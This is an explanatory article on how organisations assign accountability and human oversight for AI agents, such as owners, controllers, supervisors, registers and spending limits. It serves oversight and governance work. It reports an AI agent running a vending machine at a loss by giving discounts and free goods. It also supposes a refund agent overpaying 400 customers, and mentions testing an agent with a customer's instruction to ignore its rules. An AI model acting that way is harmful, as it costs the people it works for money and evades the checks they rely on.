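# Who answers for AI agents at work: supervisors, controllers and governance committees

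## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, such as by sending a payment or changing a file. A retailer's agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, check the returns policy and refund the customer without staff approving any of the steps. *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says businesses already use agents in areas including customer service, sales, software operations and internal administration.

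Accountability for an AI agent requires one person to explain what the agent did, another who can question that explanation, and consequences if the explanation is poor. This is hard to arrange, partly because several companies are usually involved. One trains the underlying model, another may build a product on it, and a third, the deployer, puts the agent to work. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the "many hands" problem, in which each party has part of the responsibility and only some of the information.

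### Why an action is a different problem from an answer

Most earlier AI tools produced an output, such as a prediction or a paragraph of text, and a person decided what to do with it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that much regulation implicitly relies on that person. An agent may act on its output without anyone making that decision.

An AI agent can act before anyone checks its work, so the person accountable for it may discover a mistake too late to prevent it. A clerk can correct a chatbot's draft reply about a refund, but if an agent issues the refund, the clerk who reads the record learns that the money has already gone. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint, a moment at which a person or a rule can stop an agent, "records consent too late" if it comes after a payment, a sent message or a changed record. Undoing the action helps only in some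 cases, such as when a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. It doesn't help when a customer has already read an email the agent sent.

Harm can also build up from actions that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude a small office vending machine to run and told it to stock the machine, set prices and make a profit. As Gardhouse and colleagues retell it, the agent found drinks that the staff wanted, but it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The machine ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A month of slightly underpriced cubes is harder to notice than a free PlayStation, because someone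 has to add up the receipts to see the loss.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents do things that nobody can undo. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from its customers' traffic, and only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. But nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to reverse, so we can infer little from the figure about an agent that pays people.

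### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Everyday speech treats these three words as near synonyms, but they come apart as soon as something goes wrong.

Responsibility means having a task to do, while accountability means having to explain how it went and possibly face consequences. The standard definition of accountability comes from Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a board or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows for positive consequences as well as punishments. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make a person or company pay compensation or a penalty, and it often falls on the company rather than anyone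 in it.

Suppose a retailer's agent refuses several hundred refunds that customers are legally entitled to. The analyst responsible for checking the weekly refund report missed the pattern. The head of customer operations is accountable, which means he has to explain to the board why one analyst with one report was the only safeguard, and his bonus or his job may depend on the answer. The retailer still owes the customers their money, whatever it decides about either employee.

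The agent cannot answer to the board in the head's place. It can generate an explanation of what it did, but Shi and DiFranzo count this among the risks, because the system that acted then also supplies the evidence used to defend its actions. The retailer can switch the agent off, which repairs the process but imposes no consequence on anybody who governed it badly.

On Bovens's definition, a log is only evidence, and accountability also requires a forum to examine it. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which parts of an accountability system a reader could find. Forty documents clearly showed how agents reached their tools, and 37 clearly showed how monitoring recorded their actions. Six clearly showed where someone could intervene, two showed a way to repair a wrong action, and one showed a way for an affected person to challenge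 it. A research paper on tool use has little reason to describe a complaints procedure, so these counts cannot show how many working agents lack one. They do suggest that builders have given far more public attention to recording actions than to answering for them.

At least one company has tried and failed to avoid liability for its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal heard a small claim from Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives,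 including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The principle is narrow. Sookman (2024), a lawyer's commentary on the case, treats it as an incremental step in the law on automated tools, and the case concerned information a chatbot gave a customer, whereas an agent might have moved the money itself.

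Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has since addressed agents that act. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies it. A breach can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it may also have to compensate customers. So a business cannot shift responsibility to its supplier, at least when dealing with British consumers. Neither the tribunal nor the CMA needed to decide which person inside the company should answer for the agent, so each organisation has to work that out for itself.

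### The people around an agent

In the retailer example, the agent's *accountable owner* is the head of customer operations, the named person who must explain the agent's conduct and who bears consequences if the company governed it badly. A *controller* watches agents at work and can correct or halt single actions, for example by blocking a refund that looks fraudulent. Blocking the refund is an *override*, which is any human decision to replace, block or reverse what an agent did or proposed.

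The *supervisor* answers for a group of agents and the controllers who watch them. She sets working limits, such as the largest refund an agent may issue. Controllers refer cases to her under rules set in advance (*escalation*), and she handles them. Above her, a *governance committee* meets regularly and approves, restricts or withdraws agents based on reports. *Auditors* check whether all these people did their jobs.

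In a small firm, one person may be both owner and supervisor. Everyone still needs to know who holds which role for which agent, and a register of agents is one way to record this.

"Controller" is an unfortunate name for the person who watches an agent and can stop it, because two neighbouring fields already use the word for other roles. In data protection law, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which here would be the retailer. In a bank, a product controller is a member of the finance staff who checks the profits and losses that traders report.

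### The three lines model

Large organisations already have a standard way to divide this sort of work. The three lines model separates the people who run a process from those who oversee its risks and those who audit both. The *Journal of Accountancy* article *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update* describes the older version, in which the lines were management control, risk monitoring and internal audit.

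The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) now defines the three lines as roles in *The IIA's Three Lines Model*. First-line roles deliver products and services to clients. Second-line roles, in areas such as compliance or information security, provide expertise on risk and challenge how the first line handles it. Internal audit is the third line and answers to the organisation's governing body, usually a board. The IIA warns against treating the lines as departments or as a sequence of barriers. All the roles operate at the same time, and one team can hold both first- and second-line roles.

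Under the IIA's Three Lines Model, an agent's owner, supervisor and controllers are in the first line, and a central AI risk team would normally be in the second. Creating such a team does not reduce the owner's responsibility, because the IIA keeps responsibility for managing risk in the first line. The team also does not count as independent, since the IIA states that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their formal reporting lines.

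Auditors stay independent by keeping out of management decisions and declining to give assurance on anything they run or recently ran. If a governance committee has the head of internal audit vote on whether to approve a new agent, because she knows the controls well, the board can no longer treat her opinion of that approval as independent and has to find someone else to examine it.

### Approving each action or watching a process

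The first line must also decide when a person checks the agent's actions. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Alternatively, the agent can run while a person watches and steps in when something seems wrong.

People also use "human in the loop" more loosely than that. The CMA asks businesses to have one, but in its refund example someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews exchanges with customers, which could easily happen after the refund has been paid. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". When a company says it has a human in the loop, it helps to ask whether that person can stop a payment or only review it afterwards.

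Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, show users moving from approving each action to letting the agent work and interrupting it. By default, the user must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's stopping. Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee the agent but do so differently.

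That is plausible, though interruptions are a rough measure of vigilance. In Anthropic's breakdown, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. A programmer whose own files are at stake probably also watches more closely than an employee reviewing strangers' refunds.

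Shi and DiFranzo point out that constant approval requests cause fatigue and habitual clicking, and that human review becomes severely limited once agents work quickly. Rather than more frequent requests, they would put checkpoints before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects someone other than the person who delegated it. A retailer could follow this by letting an agent issue small refunds and holding large or unusual ones for a controller to approve.

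### Three layers of oversight

A controller who sees one refund at a time will not notice that the agent treats one group of customers worse than another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers to address this problem. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, and the paper uses a hospital as its example.

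A hospital uses an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist sees that the tool has got one patient's scan wrong and changes the report. A clinical safety officer reviews figures from many patients, notices a pattern in the errors and considers whether they are leading doctors to treat too much or too little. The radiology governance committee then limits the tool to certain groups of patients.

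| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The tool's output for one patient, continuously during clinical work | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, escalate |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, AI oversight committees | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, at scheduled reviews or after an incident | Retrain the tool, change local protocols, restrict or suspend its use |
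| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event reports, departures from approved use | Require retraining, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

The governance committee belongs to the systemic layer, although its name may suggest compliance. It judges whether the tool works well enough for these patients, while compliance staff and regulators enforce existing legal or contractual requirements. The layers do not match the three lines. Controllers and supervisors are both in the first line, but controllers work in real time and supervisors spend much of their day looking at patterns. Regulators belong to the compliance layer but to none of the company's lines.

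Each layer also needs the others to share information. If the radiologist corrects ten reports but tells nobody, those ten patients are safe, but the tool keeps making the same mistake. Gaube and colleagues write that systemic oversight can fail when logging is incomplete or when averages hide clinically important errors.

At the hospital, the scanning tool advises and a radiologist signs the report. The retailer's refund agent has no such signatory unless the company creates one, so real-time oversight of it may be limited or may catch problems only after the fact. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need limits built in before deployment.

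Their evidence for the framework is also modest. They filled in a template based on it for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This can show whether the framework describes real arrangements, but not whether it prevents harm. The exercise was useful in the hiring case, where two people formally oversaw the same system. Writing down their roles and decision thresholds exposed the risk that each would leave oversight to the other.

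## How does an organisation decide who answers for an agent?

A company has to choose an agent's accountable owner before anything goes wrong. If it waits until afterwards, the people involved have reason to blame one another. The simplest precaution is a register that lists every agent the company runs and names the owner of each.

### What goes in the register

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a short entry for each agent. It has a named owner, a one-line purpose that the owner writes, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. They compare this to a power of attorney, which gives control to a named person in writing and within limits, and which the giver can take back. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's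 Infocomm Media Development Authority, also wants each agent to have its own identity in the company's systems. For the retailer's refund agent, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer operations, by name |
| Purpose | Refund customers who return goods within 30 days |
| Permissions | Read orders and complaints; pay refunds of up to £50; pass larger ones to a controller |
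| Identity | Its own login, registered to the customer operations department |
| Expiry | 31 March, unless the owner renews it |

The owner should be a person. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for someone with defined authority rather than a committee or a job title. IMDA is less strict and lets a company tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a "supervising agent", which is another AI agent that coordinates the first. That may be enough to trace an action. But a department can't explain itself to a board, and if the register names a supervising agent, someone still has to answer for that agent.

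A specific written purpose lets people other than the owner judge whether the agent is doing its job. If the purpose is "refund customers who return goods within 30 days", an auditor who finds a refund to a customer who kept the goods knows something is wrong. The auditor couldn't tell that from "handle refunds", which would cover almost anything.

An agent's permissions should follow from its purpose. IMDA prefers limits built into the software over instructions in the agent's prompt, because an agent can't misuse a tool it can't call. In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, decided where to set limits by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits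 a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Giving an agent its own identity also keeps its actions separate in the records. If it uses an employee's login, the records will attribute any refunds it pays to that employee. IMDA wants records to show whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular person, and its rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This is difficult with existing login systems, which are typically designed for one user with fixed permissions. An agent may work for several people with different permissions, or create further agents to do parts of its task.

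The expiry date forces somebody to look at the agent again, though they may renew it out of habit. The owner needs a reminder well before the date, because a refund agent that stops without warning leaves customers waiting.

### When the owner leaves and the agent keeps running

Suppose the head of customer operations resigns in June, but the agent still runs whenever a complaint arrives. In August the retailer cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. Nobody updates the agent, and its warnings go to a mailbox no one reads. An engineer who eventually finds it may hesitate to switch it off because she can't tell who depends on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the agent stores the instruction but not the purpose behind it.

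The expiry date would stop this agent eventually, but by then it could have run without an owner for nine months. It would be safer to transfer each agent to a new owner before the old one leaves, and to suspend any agent that nobody will take. An abandoned agent is also a security problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security non-profit, uses the phrase "retirement debt" for the permissions and credentials that agents keep after people stop using them.

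Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents on their systems, while only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. They warn readers to treat the numbers as rough. Token Security, which sells control tools, commissioned the survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026.

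The 82% refers to agents that were previously unknown, not necessarily unapproved. A sales manager may have approved an agent without telling the security team, in which case it has an owner the survey respondents didn't know about. The sponsor also has an obvious interest in the result. Still, Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that 68% of respondents were highly confident they could see the agents on their networks. Many respondents must therefore have been confident despite having found agents they didn't know about, which is a good reason to check a register against what is running.

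### Four candidates and 400 wrong refunds

Suppose the register lists the refund agent's limit as £50, but the limit in the software is £500. Over one weekend the agent wrongly pays 400 customers an average of £120 each, and the retailer loses £48,000. The customers are unlikely to complain, so the retailer finds out only when someone looks at the accounts on Monday.

The owner could be whoever launched the task. This works well for a programmer who gives a coding agent a job and inspects the result. It doesn't suit the refund agent, because a customer's complaint launches each refund, and the 400 customers aren't responsible for the retailer's limit. If an employee had started the agent on Friday evening, she could explain when it began but probably not why it could spend £500. IMDA's rule of thumb would still have helped, because if she could approve only £50 herself, an agent acting for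 her should have stopped at £50 too.

The engineers who built the agent are better placed to find and correct the wrong number. If one of them typed an extra zero, that engineer is responsible for the error. But if customer operations asked for £500 and later recorded £50, the engineers built what their colleagues asked for. They also have no authority to decide how much the retailer should risk on an unchecked refund, and they may be working on something else by the time of the bad weekend.

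If the retailer bought the agent and the product failed to apply a correct £50 setting, the seller may owe the retailer compensation, depending on the contract. But the seller doesn't set the retailer's refund policy and can't explain to the retailer's board why nobody was watching the payments. According to the CMA's guidance, buying an agent doesn't transfer the retailer's duties to consumers to the seller.

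That leaves the head of customer operations, who owns the business process. He chose to automate refunds, he controls the budget, and he can lower the limit or stop the agent. He may never have seen the setting, but he can fairly be asked who approved the limit, whether anyone compared it with the software, and why 400 payments went out before anyone noticed. The board will want those answers whether the cause was a typing error, a bad decision or a faulty product, so I would make the process owner the default choice for an agent like this one.

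The person who answers for an agent needs real authority over it for this to be fair. It is harder to say whether anyone can answer for actions they had no chance to check. The engineers and the seller answer to this person for their own parts, and this person answers to the board for the whole.

A case study in the Singapore framework shows one way to tie a spending limit to a person. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the head of human resources issues a digital authorisation to a payroll agent before each monthly run. The authorisation caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside its terms. With a similar system, the retailer's engineers couldn't have raised the refund limit without the owner's authorisation. But if the owner had authorised £500 by mistake, the hardware would have enforced that limit.

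Two agents with different owners can work against each other. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each may be doing what its owner wants. The company then needs someone senior to both owners to decide which goal comes first. The register should let the company see the conflict before customers do.

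### Dividing the work inside the company

After naming an owner for an agent, a company still has to decide who does the work. Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May, adding case studies after feedback from more than 60 companies. In the launch announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, says that humans are "ultimately accountable" but doesn't specify which humans. The framework suggests how a company might divide responsibilities between four groups. The last column of the table below applies this division to the 400 refunds.

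| Group | Responsibilities in the framework | A question after the bad weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers, such as directors and department heads | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and escalation processes | Who decided how much the agent could pay without approval? |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor agents; teach people to use them | Did anyone test a refund of £51? |
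| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline protections and test the agent against attacks | Could an outsider have raised the limit? |
| Users | Use agents responsibly, attend training and report problems | Did an employee see an odd refund and report it? |

IMDA presents this as an illustration, since companies are organised differently. It is useful for finding gaps. Testing a £51 refund, for instance, takes a product team a few minutes and would have exposed the wrong limit before launch. But a company could fill every row and still have nobody answering for the whole agent, because each group could show that it had done its own part.

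In its case study, PwC Singapore fills that gap with a "use case owner" for three coordinated agents that draft sections of internal reports. The owner confirms that there is a legitimate business need and remains accountable for responsible use and proper human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, an internal group called the AI Factory builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. This is close to the arrangement I suggested for the retailer, but PwC has an easier job because its specialists can correct errors before a draft goes into a report, while the retailer's agent pays refunds without prior review.

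The allocation of responsibility also needs to remain clear when the agent changes. IMDA suggests that a company may need a full governance review when it updates the model or changes an agent's autonomy, while a small edit to the prompt can have a lighter process. Under such a rule, a request to raise the refund limit from £50 to £500 would go back to the people who approved the original limit.

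### Suppliers and other companies' agents

The framework divides outside suppliers into model developers, platform providers, tool providers and firms that build complete agent systems. It gives none of them a fixed share of the blame, and IMDA advises the deployer to use contracts to settle obligations on matters such as security, performance and data protection. The deployer should also ask for disclosures about what the agent can do, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of its tool calls. If the supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. For example, if a product lacks detailed logs, the retailer might let it answer questions about opening hours but not pay refunds.

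This advice assumes that the buyer has some bargaining power. JPMorganChase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, says that governing bought-in agents well may depend on information and technical features that only the supplier can provide. It suggests policies that set minimum controls for suppliers. A mid-sized retailer will probably struggle to negotiate such controls alone if one of the world's largest banks wants help with them.

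Contracts also don't cover every agent involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and systems with no central authority. The deployer has fewer controls in the second type than in the first, and fewest in the third. Suppose a customer sends her own shopping agent to argue for a refund. The retailer's owner can still stop the retailer's agent or tighten its limit, but he has no authority over the customer's agent. He can reasonably answer for how his agent responded, but not for what hers asked.

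### Owning an agent and overseeing it

JPMorganChase distinguishes accountability from oversight. It defines accountability as identifiable human ownership of an agentic system, including its approved use, its controls and the material decisions or actions taken through it. Oversight means the ways of monitoring, challenging or intervening in what the system does. A company can automate some oversight, for example with an alert when weekend refunds exceed their normal total, but the head of customer operations remains accountable for whether there is an alert and whether anyone is available to respond.

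Named human accountability is the last of eight practices in the bank's submission. It would also:

- make an agent's actions traceable and distinguishable from a person's
- restrict the systems an agent can reach
- define its identity, delegated authority and permissions
- check its authority at the moment it acts
- set points at which it must stop or ask a person
- test it before and during use
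- keep ways to halt or override it

The bank would also keep records of who authorised important actions, within what limits, and how that authority passed from one step to the next. For the retailer, such a record could show whether the £500 limit came from the owner, an engineer or the supplier's default settings. This is more useful than knowing only that the agent had "permission" to spend £500, because the retailer can see which part of the process to fix.

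JPMorganChase says little about how well any of this works. It is still building the framework to support more advanced agents, and it concedes that many of the practices are at an early stage. It is also using the submission to argue for flexible rules before an international body. It repeatedly asks that controls be proportionate to risk and says that the right accountability model may vary with the firm and the agent. That is sensible up to a point, since an agent that books meeting rooms needs less attention than one that moves money. But naming an owner takes less effort than anything else on the list, so even trivial agents should probably have one.

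### How many workers know who is accountable?

Asana, which sells work management software, commissioned a survey of knowledge workers in August 2025. According to HR Dive, it covered 2,025 people in the United States and Britain. Carey (2025), in *Why Workers Still Hesitate To Embrace Their AI Colleagues*, reports that a third of workers say no one is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake, or that they don't know who is.

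Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'* reports that the sample included 1,021 British workers. According to DIGIT, 20% of them blamed the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said no one was accountable or didn't know. Workers seem to look first at the people nearest the software. The three named candidates don't include the head of the business process, who looked like the best choice for the refund agent.

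These answers measure what workers believe, and a company may have a good register that most of its staff have never seen. Even so, an agent's owner is little use to an employee who notices strange refunds on a Saturday and doesn't know whom to call. IMDA recommends that companies give users a human to contact when an agent malfunctions or they disagree with its decision.

ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* describes the same Asana result as a third of workers not knowing whom to contact about an AI problem. That is slightly different from not knowing who is accountable, since an employee may know the helpdesk's number but not who answers for the problem. ITPro also cites the Wharton business school's 2025 AI adoption report, in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer. The article doesn't give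 the sample or the sponsor, so I would put little weight on the exact fraction. The figure also measures something broader than agent ownership, because whether a company has a chief AI officer doesn't establish whether each of its agents has an owner.

### Do agents need a new kind of management?

In 2025, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether holding agentic AI accountable "requires new management approaches". The Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% agreed and 25% disagreed. The organisers chose the panellists, so the percentages reflect the views of an informed group, not of managers in general.

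Jai Ganesh, chief product officer at Harman International, argues that traditional management systems suit predictable software. He wants companies to define each agent's role, the decisions it may make, and when it must escalate. The magazine adds that human workers have similar rules, but that these are implicit and rely on the judgement of manager and worker. Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, says that companies did not build today's workflows for the speed and scale of AI. She wants processes that let people trace decisions and intervene in them.

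Ben Dias, chief scientist for AI at the airline group IAG, disagrees. Managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, he says, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. He calls an agent "a new type of team member". Amit Shah of the software company Instalily.ai also disagrees. He says governance starts with naming one accountable human, and suspects that people often ask for new oversight models to avoid doing so.

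Part of the disagreement is over whether software can be accountable at all. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF says it can't, and that the people who make and deploy it are accountable. One could agree with him and still think those people need new methods. Comparing an agent to a team member also has limits. JPMorganChase warns against treating agents as "synthetic employees". Unlike an employee, an agent can't face consequences for a bad decision.

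I think Shah is right that a company should start by naming an owner for an agent, and existing management practice is good enough for that. But naming an owner wasn't enough to prevent the 400 refunds. The retailer had a named owner and a written £50 limit, so it had followed some of Ganesh's advice too, but it failed to compare the written limit with the one in the software.

The agent paid 400 bad refunds over the weekend. A clerk with the wrong limit might have paid a dozen, and might well have asked a colleague about the first large one. The retailer can keep its rule that a manager answers for refunds, but it now needs to test limits before launch and have a way to stop bad payments when staff are away.

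## What do the people who supervise agents have to do?

The head of customer operations answers for the retailer's refund agent, but he runs a whole department and can't watch payments himself. Controllers and supervisors have to set the agent's limits, watch it, stop it when it goes wrong and fix any problems it caused customers.

### Controllers and supervisors in air traffic control

Air traffic control also separates these two jobs. Gaube and colleagues use it as a worked example for their oversight template, a form for recording who watches an AI system, what they look at and what they may do about it. Each controller directs the aircraft in one sector of airspace. AI tools predict where aircraft will go, warn of possible collisions and recommend new routes, and the controller decides whether to follow the advice.

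A supervisor watches several sectors at once, tracking how well the tools are working and how busy the controllers are. She can merge two quiet sectors or split one that has become too busy. She also compares controllers' reports. A controller may reasonably ignore one false collision warning, but if three controllers report the same false warning, the supervisor has reason to suspect the tool.

A retailer could treat types of complaint as its sectors, with one controller watching returns, another deliveries and a third billing. For a customer-service agent, the duties might divide like this:

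| When | Controller | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Tries test cases and reports odd answers | Sets limits and approval tiers; decides whether the agent has passed its tests |
| While it works | Approves or blocks larger refunds; corrects wrong replies; escalates unusual cases; hands open cases to the next shift | Watches refund totals and controllers' workload; moves controllers to busy queues; lowers limits; decides escalated cases |
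| Afterwards | Corrects the customer's record and pays what the retailer owes | Looks for other customers with the same problem; finds the cause; has the fix tested; reports to the owner |

The template lists two ways this can fail in air traffic control. Controllers may have too much to do, and it may be unclear whether the controller or the supervisor should act. The retailer faces both risks, and its agent also pays small refunds before anyone sees them.

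### Before the agent starts

The supervisor first has to decide how much damage the agent can be allowed to do before somebody notices. She needs to limit the total refunded as well as the size of each refund, because an agent can make many small payments. Suppose genuine refunds come to about £3,000 on a normal weekend and she sets a cap of £6,000. An agent wrongly paying out £120 at a time would have stopped after 50 refunds at most, and the retailer would have lost no more than £6,000 instead of £48,000. She would have to raise the cap after Christmas, when people return presents, or the agent would stop while paying genuine refunds.

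She then decides who may approve which claims. The agent might pay up to £50 by itself, a controller might approve up to £500, and the supervisor might take larger claims. The amount shouldn't be the only criterion, though, because a £20 refund for a child's toy that overheated deserves more attention than a £200 refund for a coat in the wrong size.

The supervisor uses test cases to check whether the software follows these rules, and writes down the right answer to each before she runs the agent. Refunds of £50 and £51 check the limit, and a return on day 31 checks the 30-day policy. She should also include customers who try to get around the rules, such as one who splits a £200 claim into five claims of £40, or one who tells the agent to ignore its instructions. Another good test is to run the agent on last month's complaints, with payments disconnected, and compare its decisions with what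 the staff did.

According to Gaube and colleagues, a change to an air traffic control system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it. A retailer probably won't wait that long to change a few lines of a prompt, but it can at least rerun the same test cases after each change, since the old results may not hold for the new version.

### While the agent is working

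Air traffic controllers check the AI's predictions against radar, reports from ground staff and their own knowledge of what pilots usually do. A refund controller needs independent evidence too. If she reads only the agent's summary of a complaint, she will probably agree with the agent, because the summary contains the facts that led the agent to its decision. She should be able to open the customer's original message and the delivery record.

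The template gives air traffic controllers six possible responses to a recommendation. Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay £180 for a coffee machine that a customer says arrived broken. The controller could:

- accept the proposal and pay the £180
- override it, because the delivery record shows that the customer already has a replacement
- modify it, and pay £30 for the broken jug
- ask the warehouse whether other machines from the same batch were damaged
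- stop the agent from refunding coffee machines, while it carries on answering questions about them
- escalate the case, because twenty customers have reported the same fault since yesterday

Many approval screens would let a controller only approve or refuse a request. A controller who can't change the amount of a refund or ask a question about it may well approve one that looks slightly wrong, because refusing it would be worse for the customer.

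Escalation needs a rule that controllers can apply without much thought. The rule should state which cases go to the supervisor, how soon she must answer, who takes over if she doesn't, and what happens to the money in the meantime. The sensible default for a payment is to hold it. But waiting for the supervisor isn't always safe. If a customer writes that her new heater is smoking, the agent should tell her at once to unplug it, and the supervisor can decide about the refund later.

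Controllers also take information with them when they go home. An air traffic controller is responsible for passing an aircraft safely into the next sector, and a shift change at the retailer needs similar care. The outgoing controller should tell her replacement which cases are open, which functions she has switched off and why, and what looked odd, even if she couldn't explain it. She remains in charge until the replacement accepts the handover. If nobody is replacing her, as on the retailer's bad weekend, the supervisor should lower the agent's limits or switch off its payments before everyone leaves.

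### Afterwards

Supervisors need to review some of the agent's ordinary work as well as its known failures. If they look only at refunds that a controller blocked, they will miss the bad ones she let through. Gaube and colleagues describe weekly or monthly reviews of trends in air traffic control, with a separate review after any safety incident. Staff can replay the incident from logs that include every controller action and the voice traffic between controllers, supervisors and pilots. A retailer can reconstruct a refund the same way if its override log is good enough.

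Correcting the software and repairing the harm are separate jobs. If the agent has wrongly refused several hundred refunds, an engineer might fix the rule in an afternoon, but those customers would still be owed their money. The supervisor has to search the records for everyone the agent refused on the same grounds, including those who never complained, then pay them and explain what happened. After the 400 overpayments, somebody would have to decide whether to ask customers for the money back, since the amount recovered may not be worth the lost goodwill.

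The review should also be fair to the people involved. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it should judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. Otherwise people learn to avoid hard cases. The paper's example is a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A refund controller who expects blame for every bad payment could similarly block anything unusual and make honest customers wait.

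### Duties that exist only on paper

A company can write all these duties into a procedure and still have nobody able to carry them out. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The supervisor then becomes the scapegoat when something goes wrong.

The most basic requirement is information. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the relevant evidence, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The refund total might be in a report that nobody opens, or in small type among thirty other numbers on the controller's screen. Or she might notice that the total is £9,000 but not know that £3,000 is normal. Adding data to the screen would solve only the first problem and could make the second worse.

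Competence is hard to maintain. The controllers who know most about refunds are probably people who used to decide them by hand. After two years of approving the agent's proposals, they will have had less practice, and new staff may never have had any. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma, because using AI can reduce the expertise that people need to oversee it. The retailer could have controllers decide some complaints without seeing the agent's answer. This would keep them in practice and give the supervisor decisions to compare with the agent's.

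A controller also needs time. If she must approve 600 refunds in an eight-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks. That may be enough to read a short complaint, but not to call the warehouse. A supervisor can do this calculation before assigning the work, though it doesn't settle how many actions one person can check.

The software has to let people use the authority that the procedure gives them. If the controller is allowed to block a refund but only an engineer's login can do it, she has to find an engineer first. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the person who challenges a decision should be independent, meaning that their pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead.

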